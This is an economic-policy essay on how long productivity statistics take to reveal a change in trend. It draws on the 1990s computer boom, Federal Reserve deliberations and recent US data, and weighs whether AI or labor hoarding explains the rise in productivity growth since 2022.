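A government could start by reading the unredacted assessment. Anthropic says it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding the evidence from officials who keep it confidential. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a subpoena to get it. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about the technology and its risks has until now come from the companies themselves.

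Officials would need the same measurements from every major laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have an internal capability index, but a regulator can't tell whether a given rise means the same thing on all three. A general index can also miss gains in the ability that matters most here, doing the work of AI researchers. Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased Anthropic system called Model 2 that is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on the general index, but scores 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent on a test of substituting for the company's researchers. A regulator should therefore ask for both kinds of score, and for the date when staff began using each model. Evaluators should also be able to run the models. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased ones during its assessment.

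Staff surveys cost little to run, but companies have used them poorly. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended bigger samples and more detailed answer options, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside party should run the survey. Because AI can make people much faster at jobs that weren't worth doing before, METR (2026) asks separately about speed and about the value of the work.

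Experiments would be better than surveys, though they are getting harder to run. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now, but says its newer data are very weak evidence of the size of the change, partly because a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour affected who took part. It also couldn't time the work reliably when people ran several agents at once. A laboratory could avoid the recruitment problem by randomly choosing some of its own projects to go without the newest model for a few weeks.

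Regular deadlines would help as much as better tests. If companies had to report test scores within two weeks of the end of each month, the scores for October 2026 would have reached a regulator by mid-November, almost twelve weeks before the first productivity figure covering that month. One month of scores would rarely establish a new trend, but it would be enough for the regulator to start asking the company questions.

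## How long a change in the productivity trend takes to recognize

Publication delays last months, but recognizing a new trend in productivity growth can take years. Growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that one strong figure is weak evidence of a new trend, and statisticians may later revise it down. The best-documented American example is the computer boom of the 1990s. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has released transcripts of the meetings where its interest-rate committee argued about whether the boom was real.

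### What the figures showed in the 1990s

Output per hour in American businesses grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. In a 1996 report, the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of 1.2 percent a year through 2002. According to the figures available in 2005, growth averaged about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Anderson and Kliesen concluded from the revised data that growth had begun to rise before 1995, so the Council was forecasting slow growth after the acceleration had started.

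The Council's projection was reasonable given the data it had. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the growth rates that economists could see each January (the first figure for each year uses only three quarters of data):

| Year | First figure | As of January 1999 | As of January 2000 | As of January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
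| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | – | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | – | – | 2.8% |

The worst error was for 1996. In January 1997 the data put 1996 productivity growth at 0.7 percent, half the old trend, and anyone relying on them would have thought that growth was slowing. Two years later the estimate was 2.5 percent. Early estimates for some other years were much too high. The estimate for 1994 fell from 2.2 to 0.5 percent within a year, and the one for 2000 eventually fell by 1.6 percentage points.

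Anderson and Kliesen judge that the published data for 1995 and 1996 showed no sign of a productivity acceleration until the third quarter of 1997, and no clear evidence of one until mid-1998. The starting date is still debatable. Growth in 1995 still looks poor in the 2004 data, and most economists date the change to the middle of the decade.

Errors of this size were normal. From 1985 to 2005, the first estimate of a quarter's growth differed from the latest estimate by an average of 1.8 percentage points. For growth over four quarters, the average difference was 1.0 point, which is two-thirds of the acceleration of the 1990s.

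### Why forecasters changed their minds slowly

Most forecasters accepted the new trend only in 2000. Edge and colleagues also collected estimates of long-run growth in output per hour from the Congressional Budget Office, the Council of Economic Advisers and a survey of private forecasters:

| Early in | Budget Office | Council | Private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
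| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The Federal Reserve's economists were slow to recognize that productivity was growing faster, but then raised their estimate of the trend more than anyone else did. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces their estimates through the FOMC transcripts. In February 1997 the staff cut their estimate of trend growth from 1.1 to 0.9 percent. They raised it to 1.5 percent in May 1998, 1.9 percent in March 1999 and 3.5 percent in August 2000. By December 2001 they had cut it to about 1.5 percent for 2002, when productivity grew nearly 5 percent.

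Some of the early 2000 jump in estimates of long-run growth came from changes in measurement rather than faster growth. In late 1999, the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed its methods, including its treatment of software, which added 0.4 percentage points a year to measured GDP growth for 1987–1994 and 0.2 points for 1995–1998. Because the changes raised growth more in the slow years than in the fast ones, they made the acceleration look slightly smaller.

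It would be easy to blame the forecasters for being stubborn. But Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, which is sensible when the trend changes rarely and growth is noisy, reproduces their behavior well:

*new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)*

If the old estimate is 1.5 percent and productivity grows 3 percent, the new estimate is about 1.7 percent. Even if growth stays at 3 percent, the estimate takes nearly six years to get halfway from 1.5 to 3 percent. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to real-time data, its estimates matched the dip in private forecasts in 1997 and their rise in 1998.

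With the revised data, the dip disappears, but the estimate still rises only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.8 percent in 1999 and 1.9 percent in 2000. With accurate figures, forecasters would have avoided a false signal, but the acceleration would not have been obvious much sooner. Giving new data more weight wouldn't have helped either. With a weight of 0.219 instead of 0.115, the real-time estimate falls to 0.8 percent in 1997, just as growth was picking up.

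Forecasters were equally slow to recognize the fall in productivity growth in the 1970s. The Council put the trend at 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977, and didn't lower it to 1.5 percent until 1979.

*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) estimates how much of the uncertainty about the trend comes from data revisions and how much from the lack of data for later years. For an economist in 2026 who wants to know the underlying growth rate of labor productivity in 2027, fully revised figures for 2027 would still leave about two-thirds of the initial uncertainty (measured as a variance). Another dozen years of data would reduce that share to about a quarter. Better and faster statistics therefore help, but much of the uncertainty can only be resolved with data from later years.

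One model's real-time estimates of the trend pick up changes a few years late and sometimes show false changes around recessions. The estimates mostly settle after five years. Official estimates can take far longer to settle. The Congressional Budget Office first put trend TFP growth for 1999 at 1.3 percent, and in 2021 it raised the figure to about 2.6 percent.

### Why Greenspan doubted the data

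Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve throughout the 1990s, suspected that productivity growth was accelerating well before most forecasters did. Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, trace his doubts about the slow trend to a meeting in December 1992. He suggested that firms had gained little from their computers because they lacked good software, and that this was now changing. Manufacturers had told him this, but he warned that nobody would know for a while.

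Orders for high-tech equipment were another clue. In a 2004 speech, he recalled that new orders and backlogs had picked up in 1993, which seemed odd in such a sluggish economy. He inferred that plant managers expected the new technology to pay off, and he took the continued rise in orders and profits in 1994 and 1995 as confirmation.

Greenspan also reasoned from pay, prices and profits. If pay per hour rises 4 percent and output per hour rises 1 percent, the labor cost of each unit of output rises about 3 percent. Firms must then raise their prices or accept lower profit margins, unless their other costs fall. In the mid-1990s pay was rising, inflation was low and margins were growing, so he concluded that output per hour must be rising faster than the official figures showed.

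The figures for services looked especially doubtful, since they implied that productivity there hadn't grown in twenty years. In December 1995 Greenspan told the committee that "the data are lousy", and he expected to wait five to ten years to find out whether he was right. The next year he had two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, examine the statistics. They found no acceleration in the data. But the data also showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely.

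Greenspan was right about the acceleration. He later said that recognizing it had allowed the Federal Reserve to accept faster economic growth than past experience suggested was safe. Policy could therefore respond before the productivity statistics were clear, though this required a chairman willing to disbelieve them.

Similar evidence had been misleading a decade earlier. In 1983 Frank Morris, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, thought the staff's estimate of 1 percent trend productivity growth was about a percentage point too low. The following year he reported that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new equipment, much of which was electronic. The staff kept its estimate at about 1.25 percent, and productivity grew 1.4 percent a year over the decade. Enthusiasm about new equipment has therefore been wrong once and right once, and two cases are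 too few to rely on.

### The San Francisco Fed's two growth regimes

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to assess whether something similar is happening now. The model assumes that the economy switches between high-growth and low-growth regimes that tend to last for years, and that actual growth fluctuates around the current regime's average. Nobody can observe the regime directly, so the model calculates how probable each one is given the data.

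As a simplified example, suppose growth averages 1.5 percent in the low regime and 3 percent in the high one, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 2.5 percentage points in both. A quarter with 4.9 percent growth is about 1.9 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one. If the two regimes seemed equally likely beforehand, that quarter raises the probability of high growth from 50 to 65 percent. Growth of 3.6 percent would raise it to only 58 percent.

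Using data through the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed estimated the probability of a high-growth regime at 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on utilization-adjusted TFP. The gap probably reflects capital deepening, since firms have been investing heavily. Labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996, before the boom became obvious.

The model also uses later data to estimate past quarters, so its result for the mid-1990s looks clear when it has data up to 2025. When the San Francisco Fed ran it with data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one from labor productivity was higher, but neither was conclusive. Even this test made the change easier to detect than it was at the time, because it used today's revised figures. The preliminary figures that economists had then made growth in 1996 look much weaker.

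The resemblance is a fairly weak reason for the San Francisco Fed's cautious optimism, because the comparison is with an episode that we already know ended in a boom. To judge a reading of 57 percent, we would also want to know how often the model's real-time estimates reached about that level and then fell back. The model is also designed to detect growth like that of earlier booms. If productivity started growing 10 percent a year, the estimated probability of a high-growth regime would soon be close to 100 percent, but that wouldn't distinguish a transformation from another boom like that of the 1990s.

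### How many quarters it takes

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of the wait:

*quarters needed ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × variance of quarterly growth ÷ acceleration²*

Accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm sets *z₁* at 1.645, and requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change sets *z₂* at 0.84, so (*z₁* + *z₂*)² is about 6.2. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, its variance is 6.25, and detecting an acceleration of 1 point takes 6.2 × 6.25 ÷ 1, or about 39 quarters. Detecting an acceleration of 5 points takes 39 ÷ 25, which rounds up to 2 quarters. Because the formula divides by the square of the acceleration, a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.

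The 2.5-point figure is illustrative. Goto and colleagues find that annual growth in labor productivity has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points in the official series. Averaging four independent quarters halves the standard deviation, so the equivalent for quarterly growth is about 3 points.

That may overstate the noise, because the series covers decades in which the trend itself moved. The January 2004 figures for 1990–2003 provide a check. If one measures growth in 1990–1995 and in 1996–2003 from each period's own average, the annual deviation is only about 1.1 points, which corresponds to 2.2 points for a quarter. The table gives the number of quarters needed under all three values:

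| Acceleration | Deviation of 2.2 points | Deviation of 2.5 points | Deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 30 | 39 | 56 |
| 1.5 points | 14 | 18 | 25 |
| 2 points | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 points | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1990s acceleration was about 1.5 points. Counting from the start of 1995, the formula predicts it would become detectable between mid-1998 and early 2001. That fits what happened rather well, since the published data showed the acceleration clearly in mid-1998 and forecasters accepted it in early 2000.

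The formula is probably too optimistic for small changes, because it assumes that everyone knows the old trend exactly. People have to estimate that trend from a limited number of noisy quarters, and the last full business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, provides 48. If the deviation is 2.5 points, allowing for the uncertainty in the average of those quarters lengthens the wait for a 1-point acceleration from 39 quarters to about 200. If the deviation is 3 points, no amount of new data would be enough, because new data can't make the old average more precise. The wait for a 5-point acceleration stays at 2 or 3 quarters.

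The formula also assumes that quarters are independent, but strong periods tend to cluster, for example in a recovery. Goto and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of a cyclical deviation in labor productivity carries over into the following year. If all the noise persisted to that degree, waits of many years would more than double.

Finally, the calculation assumes a single test on a date chosen in advance. Someone who repeats the test every quarter will eventually get a false alarm, and avoiding that requires a stricter threshold, which means a longer wait.

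### The third quarter of 2026

The latest figures show why a single quarter is weak evidence of a change in trend. On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that labor productivity had grown 3.6 percent in the third quarter. On 8 December it raised this to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that economists had expected 4.5 percent after GDP was revised up.

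These are annual rates: the BLS calculates how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent in the three months, compared with 0.9 percent in the first estimate. Annualizing turned an error of 0.3 percent in output per hour into a revision of 1.3 points.

Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. Growth was 4.9 percent in the third quarter and 2.1 percent in the second, so it must have averaged only about 1.3 percent in the two quarters before. If the old trend of 1.5 percent still held, and quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points, growth would reach 4.9 percent or more in about one quarter in ten, and 2.4 percent or more in about one year in four.

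The longer record is somewhat stronger evidence. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, 0.8 points faster than in the previous business cycle. A difference at least that large would arise by chance over 27 quarters about 5 percent of the time if the standard deviation of quarterly growth is 2.5 points, and 8 percent of the time if it is 3 points. Allowing for uncertainty about the old trend would raise these probabilities and weaken the evidence. The recent pace is also close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent a year.

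Greenspan might have been more impressed. In the 1990s he paid particular attention to nonfinancial corporations, whose output he considered better measured than that of business as a whole, and he was persuaded by the combination of rising productivity, falling labor cost per unit and rising profit per unit. Nonfinancial corporations' productivity grew at an annual rate of 8.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 5.0 percent over the year, while their labor cost per unit fell 0.8 percent and their profit per unit rose 18.7 percent over the year.

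The corporate measure should be used with care. The BLS revised productivity growth for these corporations by an average of 2.05 points a quarter, compared with 1.84 for nonfarm business as a whole, according to Anderson and Kliesen (2005). Productivity in manufacturing, another sector that Greenspan trusted, fell 0.1 percent over the year. Even a real acceleration in corporate productivity wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

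### Which changes would show up quickly

A sudden jump of 5 points could show up in the official figures within a year. With a deviation of 3 points, the test needs three quarters of data, and the third figure comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends, so the wait is about ten months. A jump of 10 points could be visible after four months. A 2-point acceleration would take between two and four years to detect, and a 1-point acceleration at least seven. Forecasters took about five years to be convinced of the 1990s boom, which lasted about a decade.

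A transformation would probably build up gradually, so the warning would come later than these numbers suggest. Suppose productivity growth starts at 1.5 percent and rises by 0.75 points every quarter, or 3 points a year. With a deviation of 3 points, average growth is high enough to pass the same test after seven quarters. By then productivity is growing almost 7 percent a year, more than four times the old trend, and output per hour is already about 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

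The figures would therefore show a transformation only after it had arrived, though they could still give warning of its later stages. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP growth reaches 15 percent in 2030, so an alarm set at 7 percent would leave some time before the peak. But the economy would already be changing very quickly when the alarm went off, and a government that had waited for it would have to make its plans during the change.

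## Whether AI explains the rise in US productivity growth since 2022

Faster productivity growth is a warning about AI only if AI is causing it. American businesses have raised output per hour faster since 2022 than they did in the 2010s, and economists looking at the same figures disagree about the reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently puts annual growth in the nonfarm business sector at:

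| Period | Output | Hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The size of the rise in productivity growth since 2022 depends on the baseline. It is roughly one percentage point when measured against the 2013–2019 average of about 1.3 percent a year. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, uses a baseline that starts in 2004, and found in August that growth of about 2 percent over the previous year was only slightly above trend. Measured against the average since 1947, there is almost no rise to explain, and the main question is why growth was so slow in the 2010s.

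### The case for AI and the case for labor hoarding

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains from AI had begun. The BLS had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. A running estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. Brynjolfsson called high output with much less labor "the hallmark of productivity growth", in a passage reproduced in Carrigan's *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying* (2026).

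He estimated that productivity had risen about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". He had also found a small group of companies using AI agents to automate whole workflows, finishing work in hours that used to take weeks. But he wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling the increase a lasting trend.

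Some of Brynjolfsson's inputs turned out to be wrong. A week later, the first official estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 1.4 percent, lowered partly by the government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The BLS initially estimated 2025 productivity growth at 2.2 percent as an annual average and 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson's figure is close to the second measure, which depends on only two quarters.

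The job revision may also be too large. Employers can safely count unauthorized immigrants in the monthly survey but leave them out of the state insurance records that the BLS later uses to correct it. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that this would bias the productivity estimates. If the correction removes people who are still working, measured output per hour is too high.

The gap between output and employment growth is also not that unusual. According to The Economist, it has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

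Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board attribute most of the pickup to factors that predate generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images). They point out that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The timing supports their view, since productivity grew fastest in 2024 and growth slowed in 2025 even though more people were using AI.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes an alternative explanation in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound sooner than it did, and have been shedding the excess since. Suppose a restaurant chain keeps 100 cooks through a quiet spell when 95 could do the work. If five leave and the chain doesn't replace them, output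 per cook rises 5.3 percent with the same stoves and recipes.

Luck also compares recent growth with earlier episodes. From 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, productivity jumped because firms cut labor faster than output fell or recovered. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace while hours have grown much more slowly, so Luck thinks the present resembles 2009.

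The comparison is less persuasive if firms couldn't have hired many more people anyway. If tighter immigration lowers growth in hours worked by one percentage point, a technology boom that raises productivity growth by one point leaves output growing at its old rate, and the figures look just like Luck's. Unemployment was very high after the 2008–2009 recession, but *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes its recent level as moderate by historical standards. Slow growth in the supply of workers is therefore a serious alternative explanation to layoffs of surplus staff.

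Lower immigration can also raise measured productivity, because many of the missing workers would have had jobs in farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 people each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $50, for an average of $95. If two of the lower-output workers leave, the average rises about 1 percent, even though none of the remaining workers produces more.

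The hoarding explanation also becomes harder to sustain with time, because firms can shed surplus workers only once. Productivity growth 1.1 points a year above the old pace from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 adds up to about 4 percent. Hoarding could explain all of that only if about one in every 25 hours worked at the start of 2023 was unnecessary. This is conceivable after the hiring boom of 2021, when hours grew 5.5 percent, but each further year of strong growth would require a bigger initial surplus.

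Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve model with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, takes a view between the two. He thinks the figures probably do reflect AI, but the machine learning of the 2010s rather than generative AI, which he says in McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* is too new to show up. That would fit the Federal Reserve staff's timing and still attribute some of the growth to AI. But it would also mean that the official figures were registering a technology about a decade after it spread, so they would give little early warning about current systems.

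The same essay describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon over whether productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent so far, so Brynjolfsson will win if the remaining years average about 0.8 percent. He could easily win even if Luck is right about the cause.

### What growth accounting shows

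If AI were making firms generally more efficient, growth accounting should show faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP). As Luck points out, utilization-adjusted TFP grew only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labor productivity grew roughly 2.5 percent. The San Francisco Fed later estimated that utilization-adjusted TFP fell slightly over the year to the second quarter.

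TFP growth without the adjustment for utilization was higher, at 0.8 percent in 2025. But in March the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that this growth had slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while AI was spreading.

This test could miss some of AI's effect. Firms may be putting a growing amount of uncounted effort into reorganizing, as in the J-curve. The utilization adjustment could also remove some real gains, because it relies on hours per worker, and some studies suggest that people who use AI spend more total time working. These effects could hide a modest gain, so they are reasons to doubt the result, but they aren't evidence that the gain exists.

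With adjusted TFP flat, most of the growth in labor productivity must come from capital deepening, which the San Francisco Fed links to AI investment. Growth from that investment would be a real contribution from AI, but the accounting doesn't show that extra investment is responsible.

Capital input grew 2.7 percent in 2025, in line with the previous four years, according to the BLS. Hours grew 0.4 percent, so capital per hour grew 2.3 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, this contributed 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth. Luck calculates that growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 points since 2013–2019. If hours had grown 1.3 points faster in 2025, capital per hour would have grown 1.0 percent and contributed 0.4 points. So about half a point of the 0.9-point contribution comes from slower growth in hours and required no increase in investment.

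Luck finds that capital growth has fallen since 2013–2019, which he considers hard to reconcile with a large investment in labor-saving technology. He also argues that the slowdown in labor is large enough to account for the whole rise in measured TFP growth. But TFP growth is calculated after subtracting the contribution of labor, so if firms produce as much as before with fewer hours, TFP rises whether the departed workers were idle or software replaced them. His calculation is therefore compatible with hoarding but doesn't rule out automation.

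### Building AI is different from using it

Building data centers can raise GDP before AI helps anyone get more work done. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, with $60 million going to imported servers and $40 million to American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. If the American builders and suppliers produce as much per hour as the national average, national productivity doesn't change.

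Soto and colleagues estimate this effect for the whole country. They add up the contributions to growth from software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. These components contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through early 2026. The net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because import surges offset much of the investment in some quarters.

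Estimates that ignore imports can look very different. The Economist cites a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. If that figure measures gross spending, it includes spending on goods produced outside the United States.

Once the data center opens, it may sell $50 million of computing a year with very few staff, which looks like an enormous gain in output per worker. But if its customers are American businesses that get nothing useful from the computing, their value added falls by the same $50 million, which cancels the gain in GDP. The gain remains if those businesses get something useful from the computing, or if the buyers are consumers or foreigners. It also remains if an AI company uses the computing to train a model, because the cost of creating a long-lived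 model counts as investment in the national accounts. GDP can then rise well before the model is useful to anyone.

In July, Furman thought AI still affected the American economy mainly by raising demand. As 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew by well over 10 percent in that period, so on his estimate AI's share is small. But he expects AI to eventually help raise annual productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent.

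### Did industries that use more AI gain more?

National productivity figures reflect too many causes to separate, so economists also compare industries. If AI explains the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries most exposed to AI.

Luck tests whether six measures of AI exposure predict which industries' growth in hours slowed most after 2022 and which industries' productivity accelerated most through 2024. None of the six predicts either outcome, including one that measures actual use based on roughly two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

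He then replaces AI exposure with a measure of labor hoarding, or how far each industry held on to surplus workers through 2021. This does predict which industries later slowed their growth in hours, and the relationship is statistically significant. Finally, because software companies, for example, might both have overhired and use a lot of AI, he includes hoarding and each AI measure in the same regression to estimate how well each predicts the outcome when the other is held constant. Hoarding remains a strong predictor, and none of the AI measures becomes one.

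This is the most direct evidence against AI as the main cause, at least up to 2024. Luck claims only to rule out effects large enough to change productivity across whole industries by then, and accepts that individual firms may have gained. The evidence for hoarding is weaker because it concerns hours, and an industry that adds fewer hours becomes more productive only if its output holds up.

Measurement error could also create a link between hoarding and later cuts, even if no firm had hoarded workers. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would seem to have kept too many workers that year and then to have cut back as the error disappeared. Measuring surplus staff from a separate source, such as employers' own reports, would avoid this problem.

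Other studies find a link with AI. Highfill and Samuels found that in 2022 and 2023, TFP in the industries that used AI most grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than those industries' earlier trends and other industries' growth would predict. Labor productivity grew 1.3 points faster, though that estimate is less statistically certain. When they selected industries by their AI use in 2018 instead, both differences were still positive, but neither was statistically significant.

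The TFP result is too large to be mainly an effect of AI. An industry ranked in the top quarter for AI use if just 7.1 percent of its firms used AI in 2022. If 10 percent of an industry's firms used AI and all firms were the same size, TFP at those firms would have to grow 21 points a year faster than at the others to raise the industry's growth by 2.1 points. The required gain is smaller because bigger firms use AI more, but it is still implausible. More likely, something else favored information, professional services and real estate in those two years.

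The Kansas City Fed used newer data, from late 2023 to mid-2025, and found that industries where 10 percentage points more firms used AI had labor productivity growth about 2 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries. But some of the industries that use AI most were already growing fast before it existed. When the bank looked at how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s, AI use explained less than 3 percent of the differences. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using AI less.

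A simpler comparison by Soto and colleagues has the same problem. They sort industries into high, medium and low AI exposure, and find somewhat faster productivity growth in the high group. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the difference seems to be long-standing. They would take a widening gap as possible early evidence of AI's effect.

The national gain is also concentrated in a few industries. The Kansas City Fed ranked industries by their contribution and found that the lowest-ranked, which together make up 64 percent of the economy, had contributed nothing on balance since late 2022. The four largest contributors were retail trade, information, professional services and real estate, which also led in the 2010s. A new technology could well start in a few industries and spread, as computers did, but gains this concentrated could also have separate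 causes in each industry.

Retail shows how hard it is to tell whether AI is responsible. Retail and agriculture led TFP growth in 2024, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), though neither is an obvious heavy user of chatbots. But stores could have gained from older machine learning, such as programs that forecast how much stock to order, and an index built from conversations with Claude would not capture that use. If Rock is right about the 2010s technology, researchers who rely on measures of generative AI may be looking in the wrong industries.

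Luck's productivity test ends in 2024 because no later industry data existed when he wrote in July. BLS published the 2025 figures on 20 November 2026 in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*. Luck's comparison across industries would have to be rerun with the extra year to show whether his result holds. Including 2025 would make it a fairer test of AI's effect, since far more people were using AI then than in 2023. If AI exposure still didn't predict productivity growth, the case against a large effect would be considerably stronger.

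### The jump in the information sector

The information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is the best candidate for a visible effect of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so this growth was about 6 percentage points above its average.

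Information employs only 1.8 percent of American workers, but the bank's underlying data imply that each of them produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of inflation-adjusted output. An extra 6 points of growth there adds about 0.4 points to national growth. By the bank's measure, national growth was about 1 point above its average since 2010, so the sector could explain around two-fifths of the difference. This estimate is rough, and probably somewhat high if the sector's prices have fallen relative to others, because its share of spending would then be smaller than 7 percent.

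It's much less clear that using AI caused the jump. The sector includes data centers, whose sales rise when other companies train and run AI models, so part of the growth may come from supplying AI. Falling employment also raises output per worker. Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics attributes earlier job cuts in technology to overhiring during the pandemic. But the cuts continued while output boomed, and Ma reports that Brown sees this as a sign that AI contributed a lot. He may be right, but one year of data from a volatile sector can't establish it. A similar jump in law or accounting firms, which use AI but don't sell it, would be more convincing.

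### Multiplying AI use by the time it saves

A third method ignores the productivity figures and estimates AI's contribution from how people use it. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu starts from this formula:

*rise in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks*

He takes about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27 percent of labor costs. Labor is a little over half of the total cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In the article, quoted in Wells's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026), he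 wrote that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI.

The Economist made a similar calculation for a single year. The share of American working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. A review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the 1.6-point increase by those gains gives about 0.25 to 0.5 points of productivity growth. The magazine considers this estimate too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively and spend none of it correcting the AI's mistakes.

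The Economist's estimate is for labor productivity and Acemoglu's is for TFP, so comparing them requires multiplying the first by labor's share of income. With a share of 0.6, it becomes 0.15 to 0.3 points of TFP. AI would then have raised TFP in one year by between a quarter and a half of what Acemoglu expected over ten. Either The Economist's estimate is much too high or his forecast was too low.

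The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on generative AI's contribution in the first two years of the pickup. If the share of working hours spent using it rose from almost zero in late 2022 to 4.1 percent in late 2024, gains of 15 to 30 percent in those hours would add 0.3 to 0.6 points a year to productivity growth. Productivity grew 2.6 percent a year in 2023 and 2024, or 1.3 points above Luck's baseline. So even on generous assumptions, generative AI explains at most about half of the pickup in those years, and probably much less.

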